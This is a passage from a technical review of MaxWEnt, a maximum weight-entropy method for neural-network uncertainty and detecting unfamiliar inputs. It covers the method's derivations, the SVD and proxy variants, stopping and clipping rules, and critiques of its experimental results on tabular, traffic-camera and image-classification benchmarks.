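In a deep network, each layer's outputs are the features of the next layer. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on every training example, while another outputs 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Their values of $a$ are 1 and 0.01. With $\lambda_M = 0.0001$, the weights on their outputs get scales of 0.01 and 1, and each adds 0.0001 to the average training risk. If a new input makes both neurons output 1, the first weight adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Rarely active neurons therefore act as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, as de Mathelin and colleagues put it.

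The one training example that activates the second neuron also gets this large noise, which adds 1 to its expected squared error. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average over all examples. A rare but legitimate input can therefore look as unfamiliar as one that was absent from the data.

For deep fully connected networks with squared loss, their theorem says that the weight from neuron $k$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next has the scale

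$$\phi_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{b\,a_k^2},$$

where $b$ is the number of neurons in the layer, $a_k^2$ is neuron $k$'s average squared output over the training data and the random weights, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance that the random weights add to neuron $j$'s input. To prove it, they hold every $\sigma_j^2$ fixed and look for the scales with the most entropy that produce it. As in the linear case, the answer gives each of the $b$ incoming weights an equal share of the variance.

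They then have to show that moving to these scales leaves the training risk unchanged. This requires an assumption about the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. If one weight distribution gives a neuron a higher average input than another does, it must also give the neuron a higher average output, and the averages of products of pairs of neurons must keep their order in the same way. They say that ReLU meets this condition when the inputs are independent Gaussians centred on zero. Strictly, it doesn't, because inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 2 both average zero but give average outputs of 0.40 and 0.80. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the outputs have the same averages and average products whenever the inputs do. Centred Gaussian inputs satisfy this because their variance determines their whole distribution.

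The last step has a more serious gap. The proof shows that the predictions and the squared predictions have the same totals over all examples, and concludes that the training risk is the same. But squared error depends on which prediction goes with which label. With two examples labelled 0 and 1, the predictions 0 and 1 have the same totals as the predictions 1 and 0, yet the first pair has a risk of 0 and the second a risk of 1. The formula is therefore best treated as a good heuristic. De Mathelin and colleagues offer it as a way to understand the method, not as an exact solution, since $a_k$ and $\sigma_j$ depend on the scales it describes.

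### Correlated neurons and the SVD version

When features are correlated, independent noise on each weight gives less weight entropy than correlated noise could at the same average risk. For example, in four taxi trips of 2 km in 3 minutes, 3 km in 2 minutes, 4 km in 5 minutes and 5 km in 4 minutes, distance and duration both have $a^2 = 13.5$, so with $\lambda_M = 0.05$ both weights get a scale of 0.061. But the trips mostly determine the sum of the two weights and constrain their difference only weakly. Independent scales can't make use of this, because increasing the spread of the difference increases the spread of the sum by the same amount.

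The second version of MaxWEnt uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which re-expresses a table of data in uncorrelated directions. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are these directions and $s_k^2$ the average squared size of the data along direction $k$. The weights are now

$$w = \bar w + V(\phi\odot z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The same calculation as before gives $\phi_k^2 = \lambda_M/s_k^2$. In the taxi example the average squared sizes are 26.5 along the direction where both weights rise together and 0.5 along the direction where one rises and the other falls.

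| | Independent scales | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Added average training risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entropy, Gaussian noise (nats) | −2.76 | −1.45 |
| Standard deviation of $w_1 + w_2$ | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation of fare, 4 km in 4 minutes | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of fare, 1 km in 10 minutes | 0.61 | 2.04 |

The version with independent scales adds $\lambda_M$ to the risk for each weight, and the SVD version adds $\lambda_M$ for each direction, so their average risks are equal. The SVD version has 1.31 nats more entropy. Its uncertainty about the traffic jam is eight times its uncertainty about an ordinary trip, compared with less than twice for independent scales.

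The SVD version never has less entropy. The two entropies differ by half the logarithm of the ratio between the product of the $a_k^2$ and the product of the $s_k^2$, here 182.25 and 13.25. The $a_k^2$ are the diagonal entries of $M = X^\top X/n$, where $X$ is the table of features, and the product of the $s_k^2$ is the determinant of $M$. By Hadamard's inequality, the first product is at least as large as the second, because $M$ is positive semidefinite.

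With Gaussian noise, the SVD version is exactly the Gibbs distribution for linear regression. If $\hat w$ is the setting with the lowest training risk, then

$$L(w) = L(\hat w) + (w-\hat w)^\top M\,(w-\hat w),$$

so $e^{-L(w)/\lambda}$ is a Gaussian density with covariance $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}M^{-1}$. The SVD version has covariance $\lambda_M M^{-1}$, which is the same matrix because $\lambda_M = \lambda/2$. Someone who used the paper's coefficient directly as λ in the Gibbs formula would get half the variance. The match also requires $\bar w = \hat w$. If the frozen network has a training risk 0.01 above the minimum, the relative entropy to the Gibbs distribution is 0.01/λ, or 0.1 nats at λ = 0.1. With uniform noise the match fails, because the distribution is a rotated box.

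The version with independent scales is the closest independent Gaussian to the Gibbs distribution. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that for any Gaussian target, the entropy of this approximation is lower than the target's by exactly the relative entropy between the two. *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) also derives this shortfall, using Hadamard's inequality. In the taxi example the shortfall is 1.31 nats, because narrowing the two weights lowers the entropy by 2.62 nats and ignoring their correlation raises it by 1.31.

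A small loss of entropy per weight can therefore come with a large loss of spread in each weight. In Margossian and Saul's example, every pair of variables has the same positive correlation. With 1,000 variables and a correlation of 0.9, the independent approximation has only about 4 nats less entropy in total, but it gives each variable a tenth of its true variance.

MaxWEnt runs the training data through the frozen network once and computes a separate $V$ for each layer from its neurons' outputs. It then keeps $V$ fixed and learns only the scales. Learning all the correlations would require far more parameters, since a million weights have about 500 billion pairs. The small network in MaxWEnt's tutorial, *1D Regression Example*, has 10,401 weights. The SVD version learns one scale per weight and stores another 20,001 numbers for the matrices. The extra matrix multiplications roughly double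 the training time.

The exact match with the Gibbs distribution doesn't extend to deep networks. Each $V$ describes correlations among the neurons that feed a layer, so weights in different layers stay independent, as do weights that lead to different neurons. The directions also come from the frozen network, although the noise changes the inputs to later layers. De Mathelin and colleagues developed this version only for fully connected layers. They left convolutional layers, which image models rely on, for later work.

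### Replacing the entropy

In their experiments, de Mathelin and colleagues replaced $\sum_k\log\phi_k^2$ with $\sum_k|\phi_k|$ because they found that the logarithm increases the scales too abruptly at the start of training. This happens because the derivative of $\log\phi^2$ is $2/\phi$, which is about 300 at a typical starting scale of 0.0067 and about 44,000 at the SVD version's starting scale of 0.000045. The derivative of $|\phi|$ is 1 for any positive scale. They call the new sum a proxy for the entropy because both increase when any scale increases.

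In the linear case each scale now minimises $a_k^2\phi_k^2 - \lambda_M\phi_k$, which gives

$$\phi_k = \frac{\lambda_M}{2a_k^2}.$$

The scale is now inversely proportional to the square of the feature's size. A weight whose feature is 100 times smaller gets a scale 10,000 times larger, instead of 100 times larger under the logarithm. Each weight adds $\lambda_M^2/(4a_k^2)$ to the average risk, so the weights no longer add equal amounts. The next table compares the two objectives for three weights, with $\lambda_M$ chosen separately for each objective so that the added average risk is 0.06 for both.

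| Feature size $a$ | Scale, log | Added risk, log | Scale, proxy | Added risk, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.000006 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.02 | 24 | 0.059 |

The proxy uses nearly all of the allowed average risk on the least active weight. Its distribution has 5.3 nats less entropy than the logarithm's at the same average risk, so the user should prefer the logarithm by the rule that de Mathelin and colleagues take from Jaynes. This doesn't settle whether the proxy detects unfamiliar inputs better. It favors rarely active neurons even more than the logarithm does, which could well help.

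The replacement also makes the solution depend on the units of the weights, which doesn't happen with entropy. Suppose the taxi learner records distances in metres instead of kilometres. Under the logarithm, the scale of the distance weight stays at 0.061 euros per kilometre, expressed in the new units. Under the proxy with the same $\lambda_M = 0.05$, it falls from 0.0019 euros per kilometre to a thousandth of that. The learner's uncertainty about the same trip would therefore depend on the units. This violates Shore and Johnson's requirement that arbitrary choices of coordinates shouldn't matter. Standardising the inputs removes the problem in the first layer but not in the hidden layers, where two ReLU networks can compute the same function with differently scaled neurons.

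The trained objective keeps the trade-off between average risk and spread but doesn't maximise entropy. Since a weight's entropy is $\log\phi_k$ plus a constant, $\sum_k\phi_k$ is proportional to the sum of the exponentials of the individual entropies. An extra nat therefore counts for more in a weight whose distribution is already wide, and Jaynes's argument gives no reason why it should.

### The value 10/d and the temperature

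All the experiments use the trade-off value $\lambda_M = 10/d$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Dividing by $d$ removes most of the dependence on network size. Under the logarithm, each weight with a measurable effect on the training data adds $\lambda_M$ to the average risk, so $d$ such weights would add 10, far more than the log loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes.

An appendix expresses the same choice for a Bayesian network, where the total log-likelihood of the $n$ training examples competes with the relative entropy to the prior. The weight on the relative entropy is $10n/d$. Dividing that objective by $n$ gives λ = 10/d, so the temperature is

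$$T = \lambda n = \frac{10n}{d}.$$

The temperature $T$ equals 1, the value for Bayes' rule, when the network has ten times as many weights as there are examples. For the paper's one-dimensional regression problem, with 100 training examples and a network of about 20,600 weights, $T$ is 0.05, so each example counts about twenty times. If we keep the logarithm and use 10/d as its coefficient, the factor of two doubles the temperature to 0.10.

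For large networks, MaxWEnt thus has the temperature of a cold posterior, even though it aims to spread weights widely. It can still spread them because a low temperature narrows the weight distribution only in the directions that the data determine. In the flat directions, the prior or early stopping has to limit the spread.

With the proxy, no single temperature describes the result. As a rough guide, we can treat each weight as if it belonged to a linear layer with squared loss and ask which temperature would give its variance under the true entropy. Matching $\lambda_M^2/(4a_k^4)$ with $\lambda/(2a_k^2)$ gives

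$$T_k = \frac{n\lambda_M^2}{2a_k^2}.$$

In the regression problem this is 0.00001 for a weight on a neuron of size 1, 0.12 for a size of 0.01 and 12 for a size of 0.001. Strongly determined weights barely vary, while the most weakly determined ones spread much more widely than they would under Bayes' rule. The proxy gives a wider scale than the logarithm only for neurons smaller than about 0.011.

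### When to stop

Users normally keep the version of a network with the lowest validation loss. That would defeat the purpose here, because increasing the entropy almost always costs some accuracy on familiar data. De Mathelin and colleagues instead save the current scales as long as the validation loss is below a threshold,

$$\tau = L_{\text{val}}(\bar w) + \frac{2}{n_{\text{val}}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{val}}(\bar w)\big)^2},$$

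where $L_{\text{val}}(\bar w)$ is the frozen network's average loss on $n_{\text{val}}$ validation examples and $\ell_i$ is its loss on example $i$. The second term is two standard errors of that average. If the losses average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then τ is 0.30 with 100 validation examples and 0.21 with 10,000.

The threshold brings the method closer to Jaynes's constrained problem than the objective alone does, because it limits an average risk directly. The tolerance comes from the data set, so the user doesn't have to choose one. However, it depends on how precisely the user can measure the loss, not on how much loss they can accept. A larger validation set therefore gives the weights less room to spread, even for the same network and application.

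The rule also changes what λ does. At the optimum of the exact solution, λ is how much the average risk rises per small increase in weight entropy, measured in nats. MaxWEnt may stop long before it reaches an optimum, and many networks have none. If some neurons never activate on the training data, or if a layer's outputs leave some directions empty, the corresponding scales can grow without limit. λ then mainly determines how quickly the scales grow before the validation loss reaches the threshold, and the result also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). MaxWEnt's tutorial advises raising both λ and the number of epochs as far as possible while the training loss remains stable.

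To choose λ, de Mathelin and colleagues recommend training with several values and keeping the one that gives the highest weight entropy with a validation loss below τ. This needs no examples of unfamiliar data. It is also a crude but direct search for the most spread-out distribution within a risk limit, and in that respect it follows Jaynes more closely than the training objective does. However, it can only choose among the few distributions that the training runs produced.

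### Predicting with the spread-out network

Widely spread weights help detect unfamiliar inputs but make ordinary predictions less accurate. MaxWEnt handles this after training by clipping every random deviation $\phi_k z_k$ to at most $C$ in size. Setting $C = 0$ recovers the original network, and setting no limit keeps the full weight distribution. The user can try several values of $C$ without retraining. The recommended practice is to run the network once without clipping to judge whether the input is familiar and, if it is, again with clipping to make the prediction. The software's default prediction uses a single run with $C = 0$, while its uncertainty estimate uses 50 draws without clipping.

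Clipping can also express prior knowledge. Without it, the uncertainty in the regression problem becomes very large almost as soon as an input leaves the range of the training data. De Mathelin and colleagues consider this correct for someone who knows nothing about how smooth the true function is, since some network fits the data and takes extreme values just outside it. A user who believes the function changes slowly can choose a smaller $C$ to exclude the most extreme networks. But a smaller $C$ moves the distribution further from maximum entropy. Clipping puts positive probability on exactly $C$ and $-C$, and a distribution with such point masses has a differential entropy of minus infinity.

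All the draws still lie around one trained network, and other networks that fit the data may be far away. To reach some of them, the user can train several networks from different starting points, apply MaxWEnt to each, and pool the draws. If five such distributions have equal entropy and don't overlap, the mixture has log 5 = 1.6 nats more than each one alone. Doubling the scales of three weights in a single distribution adds 2.1 nats. Weight entropy therefore increases very little when the draws cover five separate regions, even though networks from different regions may disagree far more about an unfamiliar input than networks from the same one.

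## What the MaxWEnt experiments found

De Mathelin and colleagues tested MaxWEnt mainly on how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. In the regression experiments, the SVD version beat nearly every other method, often by a wide margin. For image classification, they used only the version with independent scales, and its lead was smaller.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input an uncertainty score and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score is above a threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones without fixing the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs,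 so AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50%. An AUROC below 50% means that the network tends to give unfamiliar inputs lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Some papers swap the two groups, and de Mathelin and colleagues don't say which version they use. Lower is better in both versions, and random scores give 95%.

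In the regression tasks, each network drawn from the weight distribution predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the label. The uncertainty score is the variance of the pooled prediction, which is the average of the $\sigma_i^2$ (the predicted label noise) plus the variance of the $\mu_i$ (how much the means differ between networks). If two networks predict means of 10 and 14, both with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 1 + 4 = 5.

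### Toy problems

In the one-dimensional regression problem, the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them. Deep ensembles, a standard Bayesian neural network and MC-dropout (which switches off random neurons and measures how much the output changes) were all less certain outside the clusters, but much of the true function still lay outside their intervals. MaxWEnt with independent scales gave wide enough intervals to the left and right of the data but not in the gap. The SVD version covered the gap as well. After 125 epochs, the geometric mean of its scales was 0.99, compared with 0.29 for the version with independent scales.

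The tutorial for the MaxWEnt package notes that a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, could have done as well or better on this problem, so a distribution over weights isn't necessary here. MaxWEnt is meant for inputs such as images, for which a useful measure of distance is hard to define.

In a classification problem with 200 points in two interlocking crescents, the other methods were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. Both versions of MaxWEnt were also uncertain in some regions without data, though not in all of them. De Mathelin and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to the sigmoid function, which turns the network's output into a probability. Outputs of 5 and 50 become 99.3% and nearly 100%, so networks with very different outputs for an input can still give it almost the same probability.

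### Eight tabular data sets

The main regression experiments use eight standard data sets from the UCI repository, on subjects such as concrete and wine. De Mathelin and colleagues found the direction in which each data set's inputs vary most and split the data along it into a middle half and two outer quarters. In the extrapolation task, the network trains on the middle half, and the outer quarters are unfamiliar. The interpolation task does the reverse.

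Every method used networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the eight data sets, for some of the 13 methods. A repulsive ensemble is a deep ensemble that pushes its members' weights apart during training.

| Method | Networks | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 5 | 77.6 | 69.3 |
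| MC-dropout | 5 | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| Bayesian neural network | 5 | 81.4 | 59.2 |
| MaxWEnt, independent scales | 1 | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| MaxWEnt, independent scales | 5 | 85.9 | 71.4 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 1 | 88.2 | 86.1 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 5 | 92.7 | 87.3 |

De Mathelin and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent. The SVD ensemble had a higher AUROC than the deep ensemble in all 16 comparisons, by margins of 0.2 to 52.5 points. The best of the nine methods unrelated to MaxWEnt beat it in only two comparisons, by 0.4 and 0.1 points. On the wine data, the SVD ensemble scored 62.1% in interpolation, while those nine methods all scored below 50%, which means they tended to be more certain about the unfamiliar wines than about the familiar ones.

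A single network with independent scales ranked twelfth of the 13 methods in interpolation. The same objective gave a poor detector or a good one depending on the family of weight distributions, so the objective alone doesn't explain the results. This fits the advice of de Mathelin and colleagues to choose a family that can spread further at the same risk.

### The cost on familiar data

The wide distributions predict familiar data worse. The next table shows results on held-out familiar data in the extrapolation task, again averaged over the eight data sets. Coverage is the share of labels that fell inside the intervals, and De Mathelin and colleagues aimed for 95%. The interval widths are relative to the deep ensemble's.

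| Five networks | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.69 | 61% | 1.00 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | −0.04 | 82% | over 50 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD with clipping | −0.71 | 64% | 1.12 |

Lower log-likelihood figures are better. The difference of 0.65 nats means that MaxWEnt-SVD typically gave the correct answer about half the probability density that the deep ensemble did. Its intervals contained more of the labels than the ensemble's, but they were over 50 times as wide and still missed 18%, so they must have been very wide in some cases and too narrow in others.

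De Mathelin and colleagues also adjusted the intervals using errors on validation data, a procedure called conformal prediction. Coverage rose to 91% for the deep ensemble and 94% for MaxWEnt-SVD, but the MaxWEnt intervals were still over 50 times as wide as the ensemble's.

Clipping the random deviations of the weights brings the log-likelihood and the width back to about the deep ensemble's level. This makes the method safe to use for predictions, but it doesn't show that the spread-out networks predict well, because De Mathelin and colleagues chose the clipping limit by validation loss from nine values, including zero. A limit of zero turns the five-network version into an ordinary deep ensemble.

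Following their advice also takes more computation. A deep ensemble of five networks makes five predictions per input. In these experiments, a single MaxWEnt network made 50 and an ensemble of five MaxWEnt networks made 250, not counting the separate clipped run.

### Traffic cameras

The CityCam experiments use images from city traffic cameras, in which the network has to count vehicles. A ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet turned each image into a list of features, and the same kind of small network as before did the counting. De Mathelin and colleagues tested three kinds of unfamiliar input:

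- New cameras: the network trained on five randomly chosen cameras, and images from five others were unfamiliar.
- Big buses: a large vehicle hid much of the scene in about 1,000 images, and the other 17,000 were familiar.
- Weather: the network trained on images taken before 2 pm on one day. Later that afternoon, raindrops on the lens blurred the view.

The table gives FPR@95, averaged over three runs.

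| Method | Networks | New cameras | Big buses | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 98.3 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| MC-dropout | 5 | 99.8 | 87.4 | 76.1 |
| Bayesian neural network | 5 | 98.1 | 94.1 | 75.3 |
| MaxWEnt, independent scales | 5 | 93.6 | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 1 | 29.4 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 5 | 15.3 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

On new cameras, every method unrelated to MaxWEnt scored between 95.6% and 99.9%, no better than random, while the SVD ensemble scored 15.3%. But flagging unfamiliar images may be least useful here. De Mathelin and colleagues note that a user might expect a network trained on five cameras to work on others, because mainly the background changes. They don't report how accurate the counts were on the new cameras. If the counts were still good, the SVD ensemble detected a real change in the images that didn't matter much for the task.

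Raindrops and buses do prevent accurate counting, and the lead there is smaller. The best rival in the comparison scored 78.0% on buses and 73.4% on weather. An FPR@95 of 53.5% is also high for practical use. At the data set's proportions, a detector that caught 95% of the blocked images would also flag nearly ten ordinary images for each blocked one.

In the weather test, the blurred lens hid many cars at around 5:30 pm, and the human annotator counted only the visible ones. The deep ensemble gave a confident count close to the annotator's, so it would probably score better on the usual measures, such as log-likelihood. The MaxWEnt intervals had been widening since 5 pm, which was more appropriate because nobody could tell how many cars were there.

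### Image classification

OpenOOD is a public benchmark of more than 30 detection methods for image classifiers. It has three categories of test. In open-set recognition, the experimenter removes some classes from the training data, and the detector has to flag images from those classes. The near-OOD tests use other data sets of similar images, such as CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The far-OOD tests use very different images, such as handwritten digits.

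De Mathelin and colleagues trained the scales for 20 epochs, drew ten networks for each prediction and averaged over five random seeds. The table gives the ranks by average AUROC.

| MaxWEnt | Open-set recognition | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 3rd | 2nd | 8th |
| Five networks | 1st | 1st | 3rd |

The single MaxWEnt network came close to a deep ensemble on open-set recognition and near-OOD, although the ensemble requires training five networks. Using five MaxWEnt networks raised AUROC by about two points. De Mathelin and colleagues report that MaxWEnt ranks in the top three in every configuration. The five-network version does, but the single network does so only among methods that work on an already trained network, and MaxWEnt doesn't fully belong in that group because it has to train the scales.

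OpenOOD is the best check on whether the method works beyond small regression networks, because other researchers designed the tasks and had already compared competing methods on them. MaxWEnt ranks well, but its lead of about two points over a deep ensemble is far smaller than the gaps on CityCam. One likely reason is that it has no SVD version for convolutional layers. De Mathelin and colleagues left out methods that train on examples of unfamiliar images, since MaxWEnt doesn't use any.

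### Entropy and detection at different values of λ

De Mathelin and colleagues also tried the SVD version on CityCam with λ from 0.1/d to 1,000/d; their standard value is 10/d. The table shows AUROC and weight entropy when the stopping rule ended training. Weight entropy is reported as the average of $\log\phi^2$ over the scales, so a difference of 1 in this average is half a nat per weight.

| λ (times 1/d) | New cameras: AUROC | Entropy | Big buses: AUROC | Entropy | Weather: AUROC | Entropy |
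|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | −3.47 | 0.74 | −3.19 | 0.80 | −3.36 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −3.20 | 0.78 | −2.88 | 0.77 | −3.21 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −2.80 | 0.82 | −2.45 | 0.85 | −2.55 |
| 100 | 0.97 | −1.85 | 0.89 | −1.59 | 0.87 | −1.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | −2.04 | 0.78 | −2.03 | 0.82 | −2.01 |

Detection improved as λ rose to 100, apart from a dip at λ = 1 on the weather task, and got worse at λ = 1,000. On every task, detection was better at λ = 100 than at the standard value of 10. On new cameras, this change cut FPR@95 from 31% to 14%. The main experiments may therefore understate how well the method can perform.

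The rule that de Mathelin and colleagues recommend for choosing λ gives a value of 100 on all three tasks, but they derived the rule from these same tasks.

However, entropy doesn't rank the other models correctly. Training with λ = 1,000 ended with more entropy than training with λ = 10 on all three tasks, but its AUROC was lower on all three, with the largest gap on new cameras (0.61 against 0.90). Higher risk can't explain this, because the validation loss was also lower at λ = 1,000, slightly on new cameras (1.07 against 1.09) and buses (0.88 against 0.89) and clearly on weather (1.15 against 1.35). Choosing between these two models by Jaynes's rule, which prefers more entropy at equal or lower risk, would therefore have given the worse detector on all three tasks.

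A possible explanation, which de Mathelin and colleagues didn't test, is that the entropy was in the wrong weights. With a very large λ, training was unstable and the stopping rule ended it early, perhaps before the loss had narrowed the weights that matter and left the others wide. For example, if there are two weights, scales of 0.36 and 0.36 give an average $\log\phi^2$ of −2.04, while scales of 0.01 and 6 give −2.81. The second pair has less entropy, but if its wide weight multiplies a neuron that only unfamiliar inputs activate, the network detects those inputs much better than with the first pair.

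### From a Bayesian network to MaxWEnt

MaxWEnt is closely related to a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian prior, so de Mathelin and colleagues changed one into the other step by step. If the prior has variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the learned distribution for a weight has variance $\sigma^2$, that weight's spread contributes

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2} - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

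to the penalty, up to a constant. The logarithm rewards a wider distribution, as an entropy term does, and the first part stops the growth at $\sigma = \sigma_0$. De Mathelin and colleagues compared a prior variance of 0.1, which stops the growth at about 0.32, with a variance of $10^{10}$, which stops it at 100,000. With the larger variance only the entropy term has any practical effect.

The experiments also compared learning the centre of the distribution with freezing it at already trained weights, and then added the SVD. All versions used MaxWEnt's stopping rule and trade-off value. The table gives average AUROC on the UCI data.

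| Version | Prior variance | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned centre | 0.1 | 65.9 | 45.0 |
| Learned centre | 10¹⁰ | 69.2 | 55.6 |
| Frozen centre | 0.1 | 76.1 | 52.4 |
| Frozen centre | 10¹⁰ | 77.5 | 55.9 |
| Frozen centre and SVD | 0.1 | 79.5 | 65.6 |
| Frozen centre and SVD | 10¹⁰ | 84.3 | 78.3 |

The wide prior improved detection in every version, which is direct evidence that removing the limit on spread helps. With a frozen centre, the gain was small without the SVD (1.4 and 3.5 points) and larger with it (4.8 and 12.7). In interpolation, a narrow prior with the SVD did better than a wide prior without it. Spreading the weights in the right directions thus mattered at least as much as letting them spread further.

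With the frozen centre, the wide prior raised the validation loss by 0.04 or less. With a learned centre the increase was much larger, and in interpolation the loss rose from −0.17 to 0.63.

The last row is close to MaxWEnt-SVD with the true entropy, since its penalty contains the logarithm. The published method uses the sum of the scales instead, and one network reached 88.2 and 86.1. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two experiments differ in other ways, including the length of training. But de Mathelin and colleagues also report that alternatives to the logarithm improved their results. The version that departs from the entropy formula therefore seems to detect unfamiliar inputs better, so the experiments support the method more strongly than they support the maximum entropy principle.

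### Limits of the comparisons

De Mathelin and colleagues chose settings for several competing methods, such as the dropout rate and the weight on the Bayesian network's prior, by validation loss on familiar data. This favours narrow distributions. MaxWEnt instead had a fixed λ and a stopping rule that accepts some loss. Researchers usually tune the competing methods on familiar data, but the comparison is still partly between two ways of tuning.

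Tuning can't explain the whole gap, because the deep ensemble had no tuned settings and was still far behind on both the UCI and the CityCam data. The step-by-step comparison also indicates that a wide prior alone would not have made the Bayesian network competitive.

A more basic problem is that detection is only a stand-in for good uncertainty estimates, which nobody can check directly without knowing all the consistent networks. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether an interval has a sensible width.

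A method's rank also depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet in *probly*, using a ResNet-50. When the network could decline to answer the inputs it was least sure of, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. On images very different from ImageNet, deep ensembles clearly beat it. De Mathelin and colleagues didn't test declining to answer, or active learning, in which the learner uses its uncertainty to choose which examples to have labelled. Their results therefore give little evidence of how MaxWEnt would do on either.

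### Follow-up studies and large models

Two 2026 papers from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay apply a version of the idea to medical images. In *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification (Student Abstract)*, Bala, Chauhan and Sethi (2026) freeze an image classifier and train a small second network on features from several of the classifier's layers. The second network is "evidential", meaning it outputs a distribution over class probabilities in a single run.

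Their entropy term measures how evenly the second network's input is divided among the classifier's layers, so it is not the weight entropy of de Mathelin and colleagues, despite the name. Layer $\ell$ gets a share $p_\ell$, and training rewards a high value of $-\sum_\ell p_\ell\log p_\ell$. With four layers, the entropy is 1.39 nats if the shares are equal and 0.17 if one layer gets 97% and the others get 1% each. The term discourages the second network from relying on one layer. The method still uses only one setting of the weights, so the results don't test whether a spread-out distribution over hypotheses helps.

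The results are mixed. For a classifier trained on breast tissue images, the AUROC for detecting skin images rose from 71% with the classifier's own prediction entropy to 86% with the same score from the new model. On ImageNet, the new model's prediction entropy did worse than the original's on all three sets of unfamiliar images, falling for instance from 95.3% to 88.6% on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Mutual information, a score that isolates uncertainty about the class probabilities themselves, reached 99.9% there. But on BreakHIS, a second collection of breast tissue images, mutual information gave 67%, while prediction entropy gave 99%. A user without examples of the unfamiliar images wouldn't know which score to trust.

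Bala and colleagues didn't compare the model with deep ensembles, and they acknowledge weaker results on natural images. Their companion paper, which also uses an entropy term on scaling weights inside the second network, reports better calibration and detection across seven benchmarks. Evidential models were among the worst detectors in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, so a comparison with stronger baselines would be useful.

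There seems to be no independent replication of the MaxWEnt results yet, and no test of the method on large models such as language models. Size could matter a great deal, because Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that the uncertainty measured by disagreement collapses as models become more complex. Kirsch suggests this happens because a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each network averages 100 independent predictors, the standard deviation between networks is a tenth of that between the predictors. MaxWEnt might counteract the collapse, because it keeps widening the weight distribution until the validation loss reaches its threshold, but the published experiments don't include networks large enough to tell.
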